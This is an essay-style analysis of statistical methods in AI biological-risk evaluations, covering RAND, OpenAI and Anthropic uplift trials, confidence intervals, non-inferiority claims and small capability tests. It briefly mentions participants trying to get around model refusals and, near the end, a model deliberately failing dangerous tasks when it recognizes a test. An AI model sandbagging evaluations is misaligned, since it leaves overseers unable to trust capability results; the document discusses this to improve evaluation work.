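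If RAND had recruited hundreds more cells, it would have measured the effect of a model that often declines to help more precisely, but learned little about a model that answers. A drug trial has the same problem when patients don't take the drug. For a company that releases a model with safeguards, it is reasonable to measure the effect with safeguards, as long as real attackers are no better at getting around them than the participants were. That effect is a poor guide to models whose safeguards someone has removed, which RAND did not test.

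When the cells struggled, RAND added one whose members were skilled at getting past safeguards. This cell scored 5.24, the highest score, but the researchers attribute this to its careful reading of published research, not to the LLM. It also started late and missed the formal review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two other cells, whose members had little experience with biology or LLMs, used LLMs and scored 2.12 and 1.25.

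These extra cells suggest that the scoring could detect large differences between teams. RAND concluded that a cell's members probably mattered more than whether it had an LLM. However, skill was not randomly assigned, so the extra cells are not a positive control. Cells with a human adviser on call might have served as one.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study in which people worked alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each cohort both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

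Each participant answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each question.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
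| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. It also cautioned that the length of GPT-4's answers may partly explain the gain in completeness, since people searching the internet do not always write down everything they find.

None of the differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. This presumably refers to the experts' gain of 0.88. For that gain to be significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, with 25 people per group, the standard error can't have been more than about 0.52. The 95 percent interval for the experts was therefore no wider than roughly −0.2 to +1.9 points. With the same standard error, the interval for the students would run from −0.8 to +1.3.

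Students may have gained less from GPT-4 than experts did because they knew less biology, or because their version had safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations with GPT-4 and 1 percent of the experts'. OpenAI noticed that students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. Even so, on two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

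OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it considered more worrying. On one question, 1 of 25 experts reached it without GPT-4 and 4 of 25 with it. The difference is 12 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval from −4 to +28, and the risk ratio is 4, with an interval from about 0.5 to 33. Even without a correction for multiple comparisons, the study would have had 80 percent power on such a question only if GPT-4 raised the share of high scorers from 4 percent to about 30 percent or more.

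### Did the correction hide a real effect?

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued soon afterwards that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis and underreported the risk. The dispute concerns the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold (alpha) by the number of tests. If there are no real effects, 50 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the threshold by 50, to 0.001, lowers that chance to about 5 percent.

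Marcus accepts correcting for multiple comparisons in "fishing expeditions", where researchers try many comparisons with no particular hypothesis and report whichever looks impressive. But the OpenAI study had an obvious hypothesis, that an LLM makes people more accurate, and one test of overall accuracy would have addressed it. By OpenAI's own account, that test would have been statistically significant.

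The correction raises the chance of missing a real effect by an amount that can be calculated. OpenAI describes a separate one-sided test for each measure, question and cohort, which would make 50 tests if the correction covered every combination. The table assumes 25 people per group and scores with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each test | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Gain detectable with 80% power after correction | Power to detect a gain of 0.88 after correction |
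|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 1.4 points | 46% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 23% | 1.8 points | 21% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 40% | 2.0 points | 14% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 92% | 2.3 points | 5% |

With a correction for 50 tests, the study would miss a real gain of 0.88 points on a question about 95 percent of the time. Even if GPT-4 helped experts that much on all five questions, the chance of a significant result for accuracy on at least one would be at most about 27 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects. It also says, and its critic largely agrees, that standard methods are designed to avoid false positives, whereas false negatives may be much more harmful in tests of dangerous capabilities.

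There is still a good case for correcting for multiple comparisons, because OpenAI had five outcome measures and two cohorts and did not single out one comparison as the main one. Anyone who picks total accuracy among experts after seeing the results is choosing the most striking of several possible totals. If OpenAI had tested everything at 0.05 and reported every significant result, it could have expected two or three false alarms from 50 tests of a model that gave no help. A company that used such a study to trigger restrictions would soon stop trusting it.

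Marcus's other arguments call for caution. On each of the five questions, more experts reached the 8-point threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compares this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people answered every question, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include more able people, it would tend to do better on all of them. If scores on any two questions had a correlation of 0.5, chance alone would favour the GPT-4 group on all five about one time in six. Marcus also points out that on one question experts were four times as likely to reach the threshold with GPT-4, but only 4 people reached it with GPT-4 and 1 without.

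Researchers usually avoid this dispute by naming one main test before collecting the data. Marcus recommends doing so, with a larger group of experts and no correction. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a one-sided test at 0.05 would need about 65 experts per group for 80 percent power to detect a gain of 0.88 points. The existing data are best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped experts find information, and OpenAI says in its discussion that the model may have done so.

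The correction also doesn't support a claim of safety. Its stricter threshold widens the confidence interval, so larger gains can't be ruled out. With a standard error of 0.52 and a correction for 50 tests, the experts' interval would run from about −0.8 to +2.6 points instead of −0.2 to +1.9. A claim that GPT-4 gives no important help on any of the questions doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because the gain must be shown to be below the margin on every question.

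### From "no significant difference" to "no increase in risk"

Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they also conclude that planning a biological attack is beyond the abilities of the LLMs available in summer 2023, which is a much stronger claim than finding no significant difference. According to the abstract, using these models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) turned this into a suggestion that today's LLMs "do not increase the operational risk", leaving out the word "measurably" and the size of the study.

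OpenAI summarized its results by saying that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" suggests an upper limit, but 0.88 points was the estimate, and the experts' interval may have reached twice that. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, went further and reported that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk". Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both studies' conclusions might be overstated, partly because the studies tested planning and access to information, not the ability to create a weapon.

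Others used the studies to argue that fears about AI and biology went further than the evidence supported. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that current LLMs do not pose an immediate risk. They criticized an earlier exercise in which students used chatbots to plan an attack, because it had no internet-only comparison group. RAND and OpenAI included such a group in their studies, and neither found a significant difference.

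Peppin and colleagues also make arguments that don't depend on p-values. Information is an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Much of the information is also already online, as OpenAI was surprised to find. Biological attacks are very rare, too. RAND counts 36 among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. If governments are going to spend heavily on this risk and write rules for AI models because of it, it is fair to ask for evidence that the models make a practical difference.

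This is a strong case against treating the risk as proven or assuming that a better written plan means proportionally more attacks. It is a weaker case for the added risk being small. If an LLM raises the chance of producing a sound plan from 20 to 30 percent, and one person in 1,000 with a sound plan can complete the remaining steps, the overall chance of success rises only from 2 to 3 in 10,000, but that is a 50 percent increase. Whether it matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

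The later steps may not be as hard as the argument assumes, either. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions, and warn that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiments linking access to an LLM with success at the later steps. Researchers began to test laboratory work directly in 2025, with stronger models.

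Peppin and colleagues also read more into the null results than the data support. A table in their review states that every study with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk", but RAND estimated a decrease, and the same table lists the statistical significance of a study by the AI company Anthropic as unclear. They conclude that access to current LLMs "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of someone planning and carrying out an attack, but do not say how large an increase would be meaningful or compare any interval with such a limit. They do write that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biological risk in the future.

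## Numerical limits on AI uplift and decisions that risk could not be ruled out

Unlike RAND and OpenAI, Anthropic set numerical limits for the uplift trial it published in May 2025. The *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes how much each model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic released both models but applied stricter safeguards only to Opus 4.

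### Limits of 2.8 and 5

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
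| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical error. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric.

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attack, and described its use of similar limits for written plans as conservative. It did not publish the calculation behind either number.

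Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found it unclear where the limits came from. They also noticed that five times the control group's 25 percent is 125 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, a model that enabled everyone to write a perfect plan would have had a ratio of only 4, below the level of "significant additional risk". Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem. If it means the difference between the two scores, the AI group would have needed 105 percent. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean the difference divided by the AI group's score, which equals 0.8 exactly when the ratio is 5. The lower limit is reachable, since 2.8 times 25 percent is 70 percent.

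A ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 20 percent, Opus 4's ratio would have been 3.15, above the lower limit. At 30 percent, it would have been 2.1. The average score of eight to ten people can easily move by 5 points through chance.

### What the two ratios rule out

Both estimates are below 2.8, so both models would have passed a rule based on the estimates alone. A drug regulator would compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit. The upper end depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic does not define where it reports the trial.

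The ± figures in the trial are more likely to be half-widths of 95 percent intervals than standard deviations, and they are very unlikely to be standard errors. With nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points would mean that individual scores had a standard deviation of 39 points. For scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 25, that is possible only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43 percent of harmful requests, ± 0.30 percent. That 0.30 cannot be a standard deviation, which would be about 12 points for a yes-or-no outcome at this rate. With the tens of thousands of requests that Anthropic describes, it is closer to a 95 percent half-width than to a standard error. A different team may have used the symbol differently in the trial, however.

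On that reading, the standard error of Opus 4's average is 13/1.96 = 6.63 points, and the control group's is the same. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√((6.63/25)² + (6.63/63)²) = 0.285.

The natural logarithm of 2.53 is 0.928, so the 95 percent interval on the log scale is 0.928 ± 1.96 × 0.285, which converts back to 1.4 to 4.4. The table gives the result for both models and both plausible meanings of ±.

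| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 ratio (95% interval) | Sonnet 4 ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% half-width | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

A drug regulator would have concluded that Opus 4 clearly helped people, because the interval excludes 1. The regulator would also have concluded that the trial had not shown the help to be within the acceptable limit. Sonnet 4 narrowly fails if the figures after ± are half-widths, but passes if they are standard deviations.

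The logarithmic method is only approximate when the control group's average is this uncertain. Fieller's method, which is more exact, widens the half-width intervals to 1.6–5.4 for Opus 4 and 1.0–3.6 for Sonnet 4, so the trial cannot rule out even the higher limit of 5 for Opus 4.

The limit of 2.8 is high enough that even a small trial can sometimes show a model falls below it. With nine people per group and the half-width reading, a model that gave no help would have had just under an 80 percent chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance, a model with a true ratio of 1.70 would need about 34 people per group, and one with a true ratio of 2.53 would need about 750. A moderately larger trial could probably have settled the question for Sonnet 4, but Opus 4 was too close to the limit for any affordable trial to show it was below.

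### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic judged the 2.53 result close enough to the limit that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company had reserved these for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied them to Opus 4 as a precautionary and provisional measure.

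Deloitte's experts also questioned both models at length. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. This finding matters because the trial alone was weak support for the decision on Sonnet 4. The trial participants had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

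Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains the rule behind the decision, which requires the company to strengthen its protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one. In effect, the rule takes danger as the null hypothesis, as the EPA's newer test for waste water does, so a small, noisy trial leaves the safeguards in place.

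A false alarm would have done fairly little harm, so it made sense to require evidence of safety. The new protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls, many of them meant to prevent theft of the model. The classifiers add moderate computing costs and occasionally block legitimate requests. Anthropic could also relax the protections if later tests cleared the model. But the rule has no stated error rate, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as sufficiently far below a threshold.

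Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no uplift, but Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence either way. If each group had four people, a single task could have shown a significant difference only if everyone with Claude succeeded and everyone without it failed. Everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude, so there was little room for improvement. For the planning trial, by contrast, Anthropic reported much higher scores with Claude and described this as an important update to RAND's earlier finding of no significant difference.

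Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards, even though they considered the evidence weak. They reviewed what eight developers had published and concluded that existing tests do not strongly show that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests mostly leave out hands-on skill and laboratory access. In their view, a poor score on a question-and-answer test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The tests made the risk too plausible for Anthropic to dismiss.

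Other developers had given outsiders less to examine. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not stated clear risk limits for individual tests, and the four remaining developers had not published any evaluations of biological risk. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of seven developers lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic had published the limit of 5, so critics could find the flaw in it.

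### A "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that had required the 2025 decision. It said that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Researchers face the same ambiguity when a confidence interval includes values on both sides of a margin.

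More data would normally narrow the interval, but large laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic also found that a precautionary decision persuades few people outside the company. It could add safeguards to its own models because it had not ruled out danger, but that was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act if they did not accept that developers must rule out danger.

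The 2025 document classified most of its tests as "rule-out" tests, in which poor performance shows that a model is below a threshold, or "rule-in" tests, which show that it has crossed one. Anthropic put less emphasis on these terms and more on an overall judgement of risk when it described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It must still address whether a model crosses each threshold, but may do so in less detail if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This is reasonable when the company will apply the same safeguards whatever the test shows, but evidence that the safeguards work then matters more.

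Anthropic continued to use numerical limits. In one trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors a sign of notable capability. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five attempts.

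The interval supports the conclusion here. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, and at most two protocols had fewer than four. Whatever the other scores were, the 95 percent interval for the average must lie above about 2.5, well above the limit of 1.8. The limit is also somewhat cautious, since most protocols in a set averaging 1.8 critical errors would still fail. However, it applies to the quality of protocols written with AI, not to uplift, which is how much the model improved them.

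Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate how much Mythos Preview could help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. It would have treated ratings of 4 from at least a third of them as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the next threshold. No expert gave a 4. With 13 experts, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the share of such experts who would give that rating is 21 percent, so this result also stays below its limit of one third, provided that the experts judged independently and were typical of their field.

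A third exercise gives weaker reassurance. Ten biologists used the model to develop plans for a catastrophic attack, and none produced a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 26 percent. Anthropic's criterion for notable capability also required results "distinguishable from prior model generations". If each model is only slightly better than the last, the results may never meet that condition, even if the models improve greatly over several years.

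### No riskier than an earlier model

Several of Anthropic's claims in 2026 compare a new model with an existing one. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview, and it made a similar claim for Claude Sonnet 5. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model poses no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5.

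This is a non-inferiority claim, in which "worse" means more useful to an attacker. The comparator is Mythos 5, but Anthropic gives no margin, so nobody can say which test results would have contradicted the claim.

On the automated tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. On a test of virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated how it ran the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic did not regard these changes as meaningful, which is fair, but the test cannot show which model is more capable if a technical update can turn a lead of 0.03 into a deficit of 0.04.

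Anthropic based its conclusion on additional evidence that Opus 5 was weaker at long, open-ended work. In one experiment, the models had 24 hours to plan and carry out a protein-design project. Mythos 5 attempted it once and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 attempted it twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second. If the models were equally capable and only one of the three attempts succeeded, the chance that it was Mythos 5's would be one in three. With two failures in two attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on Opus 5's success rate is 78 percent.

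The way Opus 5 failed is more informative than its failure rate. Anthropic reports several instances in which the model got stuck checking its own work. These failures are a good reason to suspect that Opus 5 is less useful for long projects, but they do not show how much less. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not run these experiments at scale.

It also ran no uplift trial and no expert testing for Opus 5, on the grounds that the model did not exceed Mythos 5. That reasoning is partly circular, because such tests could have contradicted the claim. But another trial of the 2025 size would not have settled whether Opus 5 exceeded Mythos 5, because on the half-width reading it would have measured the difference between the two models only to within about 18 points.

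Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had expanded safeguards that restricted access to biological research capabilities with both helpful and harmful uses. In 2025, Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not show that the model was far enough below a limit. For Opus 5, it accepted much weaker evidence that the model was below its comparator, and apparently applied lighter safeguards as a result.

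The comparator, Mythos 5, also carries some risk of its own. Anthropic judged it below the threshold for helping develop novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Even a large trial showing that Opus 5 is no riskier than Mythos 5 would not show how risky either model is.

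Repeated comparisons with recent models also allow biocreep, in which small differences add up, as in trials of successive drugs. In the 2025 trial, Sonnet 4's ratio was 11 percent higher than Sonnet 3.7's, a difference far too small for such a trial to detect. After six increases of that size, the ratio would rise from 1.53 to about 2.9, above the limit of 2.8, although each model would have looked much like the one before.

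Anthropic has some protection against this because it measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023, and tests its most capable models against a threshold that does not depend on their predecessors. However, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond past catastrophes. Anthropic had admitted in April that, read literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

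The older wording was probably too broad to be useful, and Anthropic had announced that it would probably change it. But the change makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones, and Mythos 5, which was released afterwards, might have crossed the old threshold. If a drug company redefined its margin between trials, regulators would ask whether the new drug would have passed under the old margin.

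For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic resumed tests with people. It found modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 but judged the model to be below the revised threshold, and kept the same expanded safeguards as for Mythos 5. In one exercise, two teams with specialist knowledge and three teams of general biologists used the model to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. But with only five teams, even if both specialist teams had outscored all the others, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. This is another null result from a study too small to find a difference, though treating it as evidence of no difference errs on the side of caution here, because it credits the model with more ability.

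Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, but *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how much the finding depends on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons, and they disagreed widely. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third scored it 0. The reviewers were more concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence.

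### "Similarly safe" models in the European Union

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer can be exempt from some obligations if it shows that one model is as safe as another. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code must have independent experts evaluate each of their most capable models unless they can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The judgement of similar safety rests partly on comparable performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers need not publish summaries of their safety reports for models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

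The strength of this rule depends on what counts as comparable. Suppose the existing model answers 50 of 100 questions about dangerous biology correctly and the new one answers 55. The difference is not significant, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −9 to +19 points. If a non-significant difference were enough, developers could qualify for the exemption more easily by using shorter tests. If they had to rule out an increase of 5 points, the test would need about 2,100 questions to give a model exactly as capable as the old one a 90 percent chance of passing, or fewer if both models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

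Requiring the older model used for comparison to comply with the code gives some protection against drift, but only if that model was fully evaluated. If it qualified because it was similar to an even older model, small increases in risk could accumulate without an independent expert ever testing for them.

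## Capability tests with few tasks and few or no successes

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers more often test a model alone. They give it tasks like those an attacker would face, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and count how many it completes. If it fails, they may argue that it lacks the capability and so could not help an attacker much. This argument rests on a null result, sometimes from only a few dozen tasks. Such results often go into a safety case, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe.

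### What 10 or 30 failures rule out

If a model fails all 10 tasks in a test, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 26 percent on its success rate. For 30 tasks the bound is 9.5 percent.

Repeating each task lowers the bound only for the average success rate on the tasks tested. If the model makes 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks and fails all 300, that bound falls to 1 percent. The model could still succeed every time on up to 26 percent of similar tasks.

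The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguished these two quantities in a February 2026 publication. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes that publication, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the broader population of similar questions. A claim that a model lacks a capability is about generalized accuracy, which has the wider interval.

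Even that interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the population, which dangerous tasks never are. Test designers choose tasks that are safe to run and easy to grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that automatic grading can favour whatever a machine can easily score. Attackers don't pick tasks at random either. A model that can do only 5 percent of the tasks in a field is still useful to an attacker who is stuck on one of those tasks it can do.

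### Related tasks and paired comparisons

Tasks often come in families, such as several questions about one text or several versions of one software flaw. A model that fails one task in a family will probably fail the others, so each extra task adds less information than an unrelated one would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed AI researchers how to allow for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The formula adds up the deviations from the average within each family before squaring them:

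SE = (1/n) × √(sum over families of (sum of (score − average) within the family)²)

In an invented test with 20 tasks in five families of four, a model solves 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0 tasks. That is 8 of 20, or 40 percent, an average of 1.6 per family. The families deviate from this average by +2.4, +1.4, −0.6, −1.6 and −1.6. The squares of these deviations add up to 13.2, the square root of that is 3.63, and dividing by 20 gives a standard error of 18 percentage points. The ordinary formula, √(0.4 × 0.6/20), gives 11 points, so the 20 tasks provide about as much information as 7 unrelated ones.

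Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared the two formulas on results from the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test. Mistakes of this size are apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical AI evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a supposed 95 percent interval would contain the true value only 57 to 76 percent of the time.

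When a model fails every task, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero because every deviation is zero. Researchers then have to use information other than the test results to judge how closely related the tasks are. If 30 tasks come in six families of five, and the tasks in a family always succeed or fail together, 30 failures provide only as much information as 6 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 9.5 to 39 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the bound is about 20 percent under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model. Test designers who can add tasks should therefore add new families before expanding existing ones.

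Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both have taken the same test. In the example of the EU's "similarly safe" rule, an old model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and a new one 55. Suppose the new model got 10 questions right that the old one missed, the old one got 5 right that the new one missed, and they agreed on the rest. The paired comparison reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.1 to 3.9 points and narrows the 95 percent interval from about −9 to +19 points to about −3 to +13. If equally capable models disagree on 15 percent of questions, a developer needs about 630 questions instead of 2,100 for a 90 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point increase.

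In an example with plausible figures, Miller finds that researchers need 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80 percent power, and suggests that new tests include at least 1,000. Specialized tests are usually much shorter, because experts have to write and check every task.

### Intervals that shrink to nothing

Researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for a success rate by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The standard error of an observed success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the model fails every task. The interval then runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly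 implies that the test proved the model can never succeed.

The table compares this method with three alternatives for a test of 20 tasks. The Bayesian method uses a prior in which all success rates are equally likely.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 20 | 95% interval for 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
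| Bayesian | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95 percent normal intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse in smaller tests. Those figures are averages over all possible success rates, and the intervals miss the true rate far more often on dangerous tasks, where success is rare. If a model's true rate is 2 percent, it will fail every task in a 20-task test two-thirds of the time, and the normal interval will then be 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate.

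Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is wider than necessary. Their main simulation gives the Bayesian method some advantage because it draws the true rates from that method's prior, although the method still performed fairly well when they changed the distribution. For a safety claim, I would choose the exact interval because its error rate never exceeds the stated level. But after 20 failures and no successes, the upper limits of the three intervals differ by less than a percentage point, so avoiding the normal approximation matters much more than choosing among them.

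### A rare success and many attempts

A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts at a task has a 74 percent chance of failing all of 30 independent attempts. With 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

Whether an attacker can use those odds depends on how easily they can recognize a success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked, but someone with 100 laboratory plans, one of them sound, may have no way to tell which it is. The odds also hold only if the attempts are independent. If a 1 percent average comes from a model that always solves one task out of 100 and never solves the other 99, then 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task still have only a 1 percent chance of producing a success.

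To show that an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, evaluators must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05 percent. That would take roughly 5,800 consecutive failures on the same task.

### Failures that come from the set-up

A model can fail a task because it lacks the capability or because the test did not bring it out. The evaluators may have written poor instructions, left out a tool the model needed or stopped it too early. This is the problem of assay sensitivity again, and adding tasks does not solve it. The UK's AI Security Institute says research suggests that better ways of drawing out a model's abilities can improve performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the computing power.

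In 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of stopping runs early by varying how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model could read and write per task. About 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty runs of that attack at 10 million tokens would all have failed, and the resulting upper bound of 9.5 percent on the success rate would have been correct for that budget but misleading for anyone willing to use more tokens.

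Larger budgets do not always help. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model solves harder tasks as its budget grows. If it does, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

A model might also fail on purpose if it recognizes that it is being tested. It would probably fail every dangerous task for the same reason, so 300 failures might be no more informative than one. NAAIMES points out that a model may recognize a test without saying so. Evaluators can train the model on similar tasks to make underperformance harder, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls how well such methods work "a messy empirical question".

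As a positive control, evaluators can give the model a harmless task that they know it can do, with the same instructions, tools and budget as the dangerous tasks. NAAIMES recommends a basic version of this check, in which evaluators compare some of their results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This can reveal a badly configured model, but a good control should also resemble the dangerous tasks in length and difficulty.

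Harmless controls do not detect a model that deliberately fails only dangerous tasks. To test for this, researchers could train a copy of the model to hide a harmless skill and see whether their methods recover it. If the methods bring out only half of the capabilities that are present, 30 failures rule out a true success rate above 19 percent, rather than 9.5 percent. This assumes that dangerous capabilities are no harder to bring out than the controls.

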